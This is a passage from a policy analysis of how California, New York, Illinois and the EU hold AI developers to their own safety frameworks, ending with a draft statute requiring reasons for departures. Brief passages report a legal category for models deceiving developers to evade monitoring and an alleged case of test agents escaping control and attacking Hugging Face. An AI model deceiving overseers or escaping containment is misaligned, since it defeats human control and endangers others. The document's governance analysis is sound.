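Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. This is a small sum for the companies concerned. The developer in the earlier example, which saved $200 million by releasing a model before finishing a safety test, would pay at most 0.5% of that saving for one violation. A public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, but the Attorney General would first have to learn of the departure.

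The legislature considered requiring developers to retain a third-party evaluator. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, legislators added this requirement to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. Developers now have to disclose only to what extent they used such an evaluator.

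Staff are a more likely source. SB 53 protects employees who report their company to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law, which would include breaking its framework. A large developer must also let them report violations anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

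The state also receives two kinds of confidential report, and neither is designed to reveal departures. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Most kinds of incident that the law lists involve death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that skips a test or leaves out a safeguard has no incident to report unless one of these events follows.

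### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers safety frameworks.

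The experts who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool", and developers that haven't signed it aren't bound by it, but they still have to obey the AI Act. Under Article 55, a developer that doesn't follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. This is itself a comply-or-explain rule, and a regulator judges the explanation, but the developer explains why it doesn't follow the Code rather than why it departed from its own framework.

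Signatories have to explain more about revisions than Californian law requires. Under Measure 1.3, every update to a framework must come with a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", so a developer can't avoid explaining a change by deciding that it isn't material. Having to describe how the framework changed should also make it harder to announce a vague improvement and leave readers to find the changes. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of approving it.

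Measure 1.3 also requires signatories with a model on the market to assess their framework, and how well they have followed it, at least every 12 months. They must do this sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that their adherence has been, or will be, materially undermined. Each assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last one. If signatories might depart from the framework again, they must also plan how to prevent that.

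If Alder had signed the Code, it might write: "On 4 May we released a High-risk model without outside tests, because the only qualified laboratory was busy until July. We have now booked that laboratory for our next two releases." This would be a proper statement of reasons, because someone could check the explanation with the laboratory and hold Alder to the bookings.

But people outside Alder might never read the assessment. None of the Code's measures expressly requires a developer to publish it or send it to the AI Office. The Office could probably get it, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their "key decisions" about risk so that they can show on request that they have followed the Code. But officials would ask for it only if they suspected a problem or routinely asked every developer. The public would see at most a summary of the framework and of the report on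 each model, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

This is like requiring judges to record their reasons for departures once a year in a private notebook that the Court of Appeal could ask to see. The notebook would still have some value, because judges would know they had to fill it in and would have to account for it if they later gave a different reason. But a developer that writes its assessment eleven months after a departure already knows whether any harm followed, which makes it easier to describe a gamble as a considered decision.

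Under the Code, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which should make companies more willing to report. The Code contains no similar assurance for developers that record their own departures from their safety frameworks.

### Two stronger duties in the Code

The Code's security rules come closer to the sentencing duty. Its appendices list measures for protecting a model's weights and the systems that hold them. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may deviate from a listed measure, for instance because it doesn't suit the company's digital infrastructure, but must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. It must then justify the alternative to the AI Office in its Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. The Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market.

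Here the developer didn't write the standard and can't amend it. It may depart only so far, and it has to give its reasons early, to somebody with the power to act on them. Most of this is also true of a judge setting a minimum term. But the duty applies to departures from the Code's list, so it wouldn't cover a test that Alder had promised only in its own framework. The duty also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

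The other strong duty applies even when a developer has followed its framework perfectly. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to contain:

- a detailed justification for treating the model's systemic risks as acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold; and
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators.

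These reasons would partly fill the gap that Halliwell's case revealed, because a developer that did only the minimum its framework required would have to argue that the minimum was enough for this model. The second item is the most useful because it gives the AI Office something to check later, just as a stated end date gives people something to check when a company keeps its chair in the post for too long.

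The timing is also good, because a developer acting in good faith may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late only if it provides an interim report containing these reasons without delay.

The Code would also have changed the argument over Google's Deep Think update. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities through an "increase in inference compute", which happens when a developer lets a model think for longer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. So a signatory couldn't just point to the older model's evaluations, as Google first did, and would have to be ready to show the AI Office that the change wasn't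 material.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are for breaking the Act, so failing to keep the adherence assessment described in the Code would matter mainly as evidence of a breach of the Act.

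Whether the AI Office will read what it receives depends partly on staffing. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs who had led the drafting backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to monitor frontier AI. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, whose tips would at least help officials decide which developer's assessment to request.

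### New York and Illinois

New York's law largely copies California's. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the governor signed the law in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, then signed the amended version in March 2026. Like California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and gives them 30 days to justify a material change. It also has the same good-faith exception and rules on redactions. Neither law requires developers to give reasons for departures.

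New York's wording differs slightly from California's. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording might give its Attorney General grounds to object to a framework full of "may" and "where appropriate", but no court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

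New York can penalize developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the original limits were ten times higher and that enforcement begins in January 2027. New York also lacks the whistleblower protection that California and Illinois provide, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so its Attorney General may find it harder to learn about departures. The law does create an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it, which developers pay for.

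From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, a requirement the other two states had dropped. Fortune (2026) described this as a review of whether developers are "complying with their own policies", because the law requires them to follow the frameworks they write.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded final passage, requires the auditor's report to describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", and to recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

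Of the three states, only Illinois will therefore require a public explanation when a developer departs from its framework. Illinois will also have an auditor decide whether there has been a departure, which a simple duty to explain would leave to the developer. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, so the published report could explain a departure that the company denied or hadn't noticed.

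The developer chooses and pays the auditor. To limit conflicts of interest, the law prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year may still hesitate to call a deviation material. The law also sets no test for whether the developer's rationale is good enough, so an auditor could meet the requirement by writing down what the company's staff said.

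Yearly audits are also slow. If Alder released its untested model in March 2028, the public might not read the explanation until early 2029, when Alder could well have replaced the model with a more powerful one. An audit would be more useful for finding patterns, such as a company always running out of time for the same test, than for stopping a particular release.

In Illinois, too, a departure remains a violation even if the company explains it, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. But the explanation would give the Attorney General evidence for a case as well as the company's reasons for departing. That should make it easier for the Attorney General to pursue reckless departures and overlook sensible ones.

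Congress could remove the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit begins. According to CSIS, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws that the White House considers cumbersome. CSIS also found that the AI safety laws American states had passed resembled what companies already did, while stricter bills had failed. The Illinois requirement is an exception, but companies have not yet had to comply with it.

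### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI because AI agents running on its experimental models had reached the public internet during tests in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes, California's unfair competition law and a law that lets public bodies act against public nuisances, such as pollution that harms a whole community. That page doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

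The remedies may help explain the choice. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, the state can also ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Such an order is closer than a penalty is to what the Court of Appeal does when it replaces a sentence, because it corrects the decision as well as punishing it.

One allegation closely resembles a complaint about a departure. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Those policies could include rules that OpenAI never published. SB 53 requires a developer to comply only with its published framework, so it would not cover a breach of those rules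 unless the framework made the same promise. The unfair competition claim can instead rely on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did.

The complaint also describes how hard it was to get information. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some records, such as protecting the security of other companies' systems. But if the account is broadly right, a state with subpoena power still couldn't establish what had happened without going to court. A "trust but verify" approach would need records that a developer had to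 make at the time and hand over when asked.

The table compares the main duties under these laws and the Code.

| Duty | Trigger | Audience | Reviewer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: justify a revision | Material change to the framework | The public, within 30 days | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California: comply with the framework | Any departure | None, because the law requires no reasons | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
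| California: justify a redaction | Removing information from a required document | The public | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: the same three duties | The same | The same | Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois: audit report with reasons for deviations | Yearly audit, from 2028 | The public, the Attorney General and the emergency agency, with redactions | Outside auditor, then Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
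| EU Code: changelog | Any update to the framework | AI Office, within five business days | Commission | Fine if the developer has broken the AI Act |
| EU Code: record departures and reasons | Assessment at least every 12 months | The developer, and the AI Office if it asks | Commission | Fine if the developer has broken the AI Act |
| EU Code: justify alternative security measures | Deviating from the Code's list | AI Office, in the Model Report | Commission | Fine if the developer has broken the AI Act |
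| EU Code: reasons for proceeding | Putting a model on the market | AI Office, with a public summary if necessary | Commission | Fine if the developer has broken the AI Act |

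## What would a sentencing-style duty for AI developers say?

A sentencing-style duty would require an AI developer to name the version of its safety framework that applies to a model and to explain any departure from it before making it. The explanation would go to a reviewer that could delay the release. Copying section 322(4) of the Sentencing Act 2020 into AI law would achieve little on its own, because developers write their own standards and no equivalent of the Court of Appeal reviews their decisions.

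Nobody appears to have published a full comply-or-explain duty for frontier developers that depart from their safety frameworks, so the model text below is a new draft. The Illinois audit requirement comes closest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the version the governor signed in July still requires an explanation of each deviation. But the auditor writes that explanation, and may write it many months after the deviation.

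Other papers make related proposals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use a safety case to explain how they had followed their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish their frameworks and certify that they are complying. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* goes further by making every release depend on an independent audit. A duty to explain departures would be lighter than an audit requirement, because the reviewer could concentrate on cases where a developer wanted to depart from what it had promised.

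### How a developer differs from a judge

Because a developer writes its own standard and can amend it, some proposals would have the government write the standard instead. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, wants regulators to define the thresholds and specify what every developer must do at each, in place of promises that a company "may pause development if necessary". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American AI policy group, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards and update them regularly, without ever lowering the margin of safety. Minimum standards would deal with weak frameworks better than a duty to explain can, but officials would first have to write them for every type of risk. A duty to explain could start with the frameworks that developers already have.

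The duty must then specify which version of the framework applies. Under the model text, a change that weakens a commitment takes effect 60 days after publication. If Alder, the imaginary developer, published a change from "outside experts" to "qualified testers" on 1 March, the old wording would apply until 30 April. If Alder couldn't wait, it could depart from the old wording and explain why. Changes that strengthen a commitment would take effect at once.

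The duty must also define what counts as a commitment. The model text covers both of OpenAI's frameworks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "no hard commitments". The model text excludes anything a developer clearly labels as a goal, because companies might otherwise stop publishing ambitious goals. But turning an existing commitment into a goal would count as weakening the commitment.

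Unlike a judge, a developer may also profit from departing. The English test for departing from most guidelines, that following them would be "contrary to the interests of justice", relies on judges to weigh the considerations fairly. A company with a release date to meet needs a stricter test. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes a legal principle that developers must reduce risks "to an acceptable level", with regulators watching closely. That may work as a general principle, but it would be too loose as a test for departing, because a developer could use up the whole safety margin in its framework and still call the remaining risk acceptable.

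The model text instead allows a departure only if the evidence shows that it will not increase the risk of severe harm. The motive can be commercial. For example, the public has no reason to object if a developer replaces a slow test with a quicker one that works equally well. But cost, deadlines and competition cannot justify extra risk.

Barring developers from citing competitors as a reason to depart is the most debatable part of this test, given Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. A developer that accepted this argument would have to write an exception into its framework, as OpenAI has done, so that everyone could read the exception before the company relied on it.

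Nobody affected by a developer's departure can appeal against it, as an offender can against a sentence, so the model text requires every statement of reasons to go to the reviewer automatically. It also lets staff and outsiders report departures that the developer hasn't admitted, which would give groups such as the Midas Project a place to send complaints. The duty covers conduct that a reasonable reader could take for a departure, so OpenAI would have had to send the reviewer its reading of the clause about GPT-5.3-Codex before releasing the model, even though it believed it had complied.

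Unlike judges, developers decide in private, so the model text requires a short public statement for every major release, even if there was no departure. The developer must name the version of the framework in force and say which capability thresholds it believes the AI model has crossed, and why. This corresponds to the first half of the judge's duty. This requirement would also cover a developer that avoided a safeguard by deciding that its AI model was less capable than it looked. The reviewer would get the full statement and the supporting records.

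Finally, a release can be impossible to undo, so the developer must explain a departure at least a week before making it, except in an emergency. If attackers have found a way around a filter, for example, the developer may need to install a new one before it has finished the tests it promised.

### A model text

1. A "commitment" is a statement in a developer's published safety framework that the developer will or will not do something. It does not include a statement that the framework clearly labels as a goal. If a developer has several frameworks, this Act covers them all.
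2. A developer that changes a commitment must publish the old and new wording, say whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and give its reasons. A change that weakens a commitment takes effect 60 days after publication. Any other change takes effect at once.
3. Before releasing a new model, or using one extensively inside the company, a developer must state which version of its framework is in force, which capability thresholds the model has crossed, and how the developer reached that conclusion.
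4. A developer may depart from a commitment only if the evidence shows that the departure will not increase the risk of severe harm. Cost, deadlines and the conduct of competitors cannot justify an increase in that risk.
5. A developer that departs from a commitment, or does something that a reasonable reader could take for a departure, must write a statement of reasons. The statement must quote the commitment, describe what the developer will do instead and for how long, explain why, and set out the evidence that section 4 requires. It must also name the person who made the decision and record any objections from safety staff.
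6. The developer must send statements under sections 3 and 5 to the Reviewer at least seven days before it acts. If waiting would itself endanger the public, the developer may act first and send the statement within 72 hours. A developer that discovers a past departure must send a statement within 72 hours of the discovery.
7. The developer must publish each statement by the day it acts or, if it has already acted, on the day it sends the statement. It may remove only what it must to protect security or trade secrets, and must say what kind of information it removed and why. The Reviewer must receive the full statement and may inspect any record behind it.
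8. The Reviewer may examine any departure, whether or not the developer admits it, and may decide what a commitment means. If the developer's reasons properly reflect the evidence, the Reviewer should be slow to disagree. Otherwise, the Reviewer must judge the evidence for itself.
9. If a departure does not meet the test in section 4, or the Reviewer cannot tell whether it does, the Reviewer may order the developer to delay, restrict or withdraw the model. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the Reviewer has asked a court to extend it.
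10. A departure that meets the test in section 4 is not a breach of this Act if the developer has explained it as the Act requires. Failing to send a statement, or knowingly sending a false one, is a breach.

Section 8 follows the Court of Appeal's approach to unexplained findings in *O'Rourke*. Section 9 adapts an emergency power from ARI's blueprint, under which senior officials could halt a developer's work for 72 hours and would then need to go to court. ARI would require the court to find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The model text sets a lower standard, which seems fair when the order only holds a developer to something it has already promised, but would be too low for a power to stop any model at any time.

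Under section 10, a good explanation makes a departure lawful, as it does for a judge. California, New York and Illinois would have to amend their laws to adopt this rule, because they treat every departure as a violation.

### A late biological-risk evaluation

Suppose Alder commits in its safety framework to finishing a biological-risk evaluation at least 14 days before releasing a model. Alder plans a release on 30 June, so the evaluation should end by 16 June, but it will end on 25 June, five days before the release.

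This promise is easy to check because it includes a number. By contrast, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR offers as an illustration and not a recommendation, requires a full risk assessment "at least before" a model goes on the market. A developer with that wording could finish the assessment the night before release and still comply, so it would have no departure to explain.

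Alder might send the reviewer this boilerplate explanation:

> Because of operational factors, our biological evaluation will finish somewhat later than expected. Our experts are monitoring the situation closely and are satisfied that the release is consistent with our commitment to safety.

An adequate statement would be longer, but not by much:

> In Section 3.2 of our framework, we promised to finish the biological-risk evaluation at least 14 days before release. We expect to finish it on 25 June, five days before we release the model on 30 June. On 9 June we noticed that the model had refused to answer a fifth of the test questions. Refusals can hide what a model knows, so we are repeating those questions on a version that we have trained not to refuse. The 14 days give our safeguards team time to strengthen our filters if the results are bad. If the model turns out to be Critical, we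 will not release it. Otherwise, we will release it with the filters that our framework requires for a High-risk model, whatever the results, and keep them until at least 9 July, 14 days after the evaluation ends. We could have delayed the release until 9 July, but customers expect the model on 30 June. Our safety director, J. Marsh, approved this plan on 12 June. The head of biological testing objected. We have attached her note and our tests of the filters.

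The first version gives the reviewer nothing to check, because it doesn't identify the commitment, how late the evaluation will be or what caused the delay. The reviewer would have to request the test records under section 8 and work out the facts itself. If it couldn't reach a conclusion by 30 June, it could delay the release under section 9. Alder would then lose more time than a proper explanation would have taken to write.

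The second version gives the reviewer several things to do.

| What Alder wrote | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|
| The model refused a fifth of the questions | Read the test logs for 9 June |
| The High-risk filters will make up for the shorter interval | Read Alder's tests, then try to get round the filters |
| The filters will stay until at least 9 July | Check that they are still on, and act if they aren't |
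| The head of biological testing objected | Interview her without her managers present |

The reviewer might still reject this explanation. Perhaps the head of testing objected because Alder had tried the filters only on questions in English, and they let through the same questions in other languages. Then the evidence would not show that the public was as safe as with the full 14 days. The reviewer could order Alder to wait until it had fixed the filters, or until 9 July, when it would meet its original promise anyway.

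Alder must send its statement by 23 June, two days before it has the results, so it has to defend the shorter interval without knowing whether the model is dangerous. The reviewer would still need to see the results on 25 June, since they might show that the model was Critical.

### Who should review the reasons

The reviewer in this example needs to understand filters, resist pressure from Alder and be able to stop a release within days. None of the four main candidates is strong on all three.

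| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Can call on the developer's own staff | Weak, because it answers to shareholders | Full and immediate |
| Independent auditor | Good, if the team includes AI specialists | Moderate, because the developer usually pays | None, unless a law or the developer grants it |
| Court | Strong on weighing reasons, weak on AI | Strong | Full, but only when someone brings a case |
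| Regulator | Depends on whom it can hire | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Whatever the law grants |

The board is the fastest and best informed of these. It should probably see every statement of reasons before the reviewer does, since it may stop a bad decision on its own. But it can't be the final judge, because it answers to shareholders, whose interests only partly match the public's.

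Researchers have studied independent auditors in the most detail. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outside firm could check whether a developer had followed its own framework, and rates six types of firm. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Reputation | Handling secrets |
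|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of how well each type of firm performs. METR, which the paper names as a possible reviewer, is also one of the organisations behind it. Still, the main pattern is believable. The firms that know most about frontier AI have little experience of checking compliance, while accounting firms have that experience but know little about frontier AI. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them, for instance by having an accounting firm subcontract to an evaluation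 firm. This costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible if the review misses something.

An auditor also needs test results and system logs, which are among the most confidential records a developer has. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to share, but they would not show that Alder's model had refused a fifth of the questions. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents arising from third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many outside firms had access and caused no incidents, but the danger is real when the confidential material includes model weights. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets developers restrict what auditors copy or write down and require them to read documents on the premises.

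Reviews also take time from managers, engineers and lawyers, and the auditor's fees rise with the length of the work. A developer can reduce the cost by checking its own compliance first, and under the model text it would already have done much of this when preparing its statement. Vague commitments make a review longer because somebody has to decide what they mean. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each commitment into a list of specific checks. For example, a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might become five yes-or-no questions, including whether two named employees are monitoring it.

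A more serious difficulty is that an auditor may give a developer a clean report to keep a valuable client. The risk grows if the auditor also sells the developer other services, such as model evaluations, as the firms with the most AI expertise do. ARI would pay auditors through a regulator-run fund, limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer, and rotate auditors periodically. Even an honest auditor could reach the wrong conclusion if the developer's staff kept quiet because they feared their managers or legal trouble. Interviewing staff privately and recording safety staff's objections in the statement would help.

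Homewood and colleagues think reviews would probably increase compliance, partly because studies in other fields have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. But they mainly describe voluntary reviews, in which the company decides whether to carry on regardless, delay some of its plans until it complies in a few key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even their most thorough package includes delays only for key areas, and its reviews, held every 12 months, would be too slow for Alder's evaluation. They also consider reviews triggered by events such as a planned release. These would suit this duty much better, but Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist any review that could delay a launch.

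A court has the independence and power that auditors lack. Court of Appeal judges also have expertise in sentencing because they have usually passed sentences themselves, but few judges have tested an AI model. A court's usefulness also depends on what someone has to prove to it. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a judge block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

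That test would be almost useless against Alder, because the government could hardly prove that a biological catastrophe was imminent when the evaluation meant to detect the danger was unfinished. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates made a broader complaint, that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Under the model text, the court would instead ask whether the evidence showed that Alder's departure added no risk, a question it could answer before anyone was hurt.

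A regulator would be the best main reviewer, because it can employ specialists, see confidential records and act without waiting for a lawsuit. It would have only a week to consider each statement, so its staff would need to already know the developer well. ARI proposes a standing team for this purpose, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks.

No such team exists yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and concludes that most of what the system needs to work, including the institutions that would assess developers, "has yet to be built". ARI thinks the government would have to do all the checking at first, because there is no healthy market of independent verifiers.

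A regulator may also be too close to politicians. ARI complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases based on criteria it had not specified. The test in section 4 and the 72-hour limit in section 9 would make it harder for a regulator to use a late evaluation as a pretext, because it would soon have to defend its order in court.

These bodies could share the work. ARI says the government could delegate to accredited firms the job of checking whether a developer has followed its framework, but should always judge for itself whether the framework is good enough. A departure raises both kinds of question. An auditor could establish that Alder's evaluation ended nine days late and that its filters were switched on. The regulator would then decide whether those filters protected the public as well as finishing the evaluation on time would have.

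A federal proposal already includes some of the mechanisms this duty would need. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, licensed auditors would examine large developers twice a year and whenever the director of the government's AI standards centre asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A statement like Alder's would give the director good reason to ask. The auditors could then test the filters in the week before the release. If they found the gap in other languages, the regulator could halt the release on 29 June and would have until 2 July to ask a court for more time.

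## Could a duty to explain weaken frameworks instead?

A duty to explain could weaken safety frameworks if explanations excused departures that are currently unlawful, or if developers avoided explaining by promising less. A narrow legal test would prevent most of these excuses, but it would not stop developers from writing vaguer promises, and they might be more likely to do so if a reviewer could delay their releases. American law adds another difficulty, because the courts have become wary of making companies state their opinions.

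### Would an explanation become a licence?

California and New York already require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and Illinois has passed a similar law. A new law that let developers depart from their frameworks as long as they gave reasons would loosen a rule that is strict as written. American federal sentencing is a discouraging precedent, because judges departed from the guidelines more often once these became advisory, even though they still had to give written reasons.

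How much the law loosens depends on what a developer gains by explaining. Suppose Alder releases a model without the outside tests it promised. The table compares three possible rules for this case.

| What Alder does | Strict compliance | Explanation as a defence | Explanation on top of any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs for a good reason and explains it | Penalty possible | No penalty | Penalty possible |
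| Departs for a bad reason and explains it | Penalty possible | Penalty possible | Penalty possible |
| Departs and keeps quiet | Penalty if found out | Penalty if found out | Two penalties if found out |

California has the strict rule, under which Alder gains little by explaining a departure. Illinois will come closest to the third rule when its audits begin in 2028. Under that rule the state gives up no penalties, but Alder has to help build the case against itself. Only the defence clearly rewards Alder for explaining a good departure, but it is also the only rule that stops the state from seeking a penalty it otherwise could have sought.

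The state would lose little from a defence as narrow as the one in the model text, which covers only departures that add no risk of severe harm, because it would seldom want to fine Alder for those. The bigger risk is that reviewers will gradually widen the defence. A reviewer that accepts "the laboratory was busy" in March will find it awkward to reject the same reason in June, and other developers who read the March decision may give that reason too.

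A legislature that wanted to keep every penalty could instead offer a discount for admitting a departure, as English judges do for a guilty plea, but the discount would have to be large. If Alder has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, concealing a departure costs it $300,000 on average. With a one-sixth discount, the most English judges can give for a guilty plea to murder, Alder would pay about $833,000 for certain if it admitted the departure. Admitting it would be cheaper only with a discount of more than 70 per cent, or with a much heavier penalty for concealment.

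### Would developers promise less?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason not to make any. Suppose a developer, Alder, can promise to finish its biological evaluation either "at least 14 days before release" or "in good time before release". It expects to miss the 14-day deadline about once in 20 releases, for some harmless reason. Under strict compliance, the first wording would expose Alder to a penalty each time it missed the deadline, while the second would carry almost no risk. Alder's lawyers will prefer the second, even if its engineers plan to run the same tests either way.

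If Alder could lawfully depart from its framework, it would only have to write a page explaining the harmless miss and perhaps answer some awkward questions, so it could risk making the precise promise. Similarly, Parliament can set exact starting points of 15, 25 and 30 years for murder partly because judges can leave them when the facts require it.

This reply only partly answers the objection. A precise promise also gives the reviewer grounds to delay a release, which could cost Alder far more than $1 million. Vague wording such as "in good time" would give the reviewer few grounds to do so. A strong reviewer might therefore give developers more reason to write vaguely than California's fines do. Lawmakers would need to set minimum content for frameworks, either through standards like those ARI proposes or by enforcing New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in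 detail".

It is hard to tell whether legal force has already made frameworks vaguer, because they were vague before California's law took effect in January 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in 2025 that developers tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance, and suggested that this might be a practical response to technical uncertainty. In 2024, Anthropic softened its promise to pause, and in August 2025, xAI was writing about procedures it "may utilize".

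Some later changes do fit the objection, because a company worried about liability might well make them. Anthropic restated its plan for independent security audits more loosely in its compliance document. In the framework it wrote for Californian and European law, OpenAI added "where appropriate and practicable" to its promise to use risk tiers.

But Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced its 2026 rewrite, mainly unclear thresholds and the difficulty of acting alone. Meta's revision that April contained a third of all the new commitments that Zhu found, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. With only a dozen frameworks, several of them never revised, nobody could separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

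Uncertainty about the law probably makes cautious drafting more attractive. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of California's law. A reviewer that published its rulings would at least show developers how much a precise promise commits them to.

### Are the penalties too small to matter?

Suppose Alder could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model a week early. There is a 30 per cent chance that the state would find out and fine it $1 million. On average the fine would cost Alder 0.3 × $1 million = $300,000, so skipping the test would leave it $49.7 million better off. At that rate of detection, a $1 million fine deters only departures worth less than $300,000.

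A duty to explain might make detection more likely and do more damage to Alder's reputation. If customers or staff leave when they learn of a departure, the average cost becomes:

**Chance of being found out × (fine + reputational loss)**

| Situation | Average cost to Alder | Gain from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of detection, no reputational loss | $0.3 million | $49.7 million |
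| Certain detection, no reputational loss | $1 million | $49 million |
| 30% chance of detection, $100 million reputational loss | $30.3 million | $19.7 million |
| Certain detection, $100 million reputational loss | $101 million | None, as Alder loses $51 million |

Better detection achieves almost nothing on its own because the fine is so small, but it makes the threat of reputational loss a stronger deterrent. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the reputational loss would have to reach about $166 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. If detection were certain, $49 million would be enough, which is about 0.05 per cent of the value of a $100 billion company.

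Customers might impose a loss of that size, or they might not care. Morrison's shareholders tolerated its departures from the Corporate Governance Code until the profit warnings began. A persuasive explanation should also limit the damage to Alder's reputation. That is fair if the departure is harmless, but less welcome if the explanation is persuasive only because it is well written.

The calculation also assumes that Alder reports the departure. A company willing to break its framework might also break the duty to report, and the chance of detection would then fall back to 30 per cent. To deter concealment by fines alone, the penalty would have to exceed $167 million. Better protection for whistleblowers and regular inspections would make detection more likely. If they raised the chance to 60 per cent, a penalty of about $83 million would be enough.

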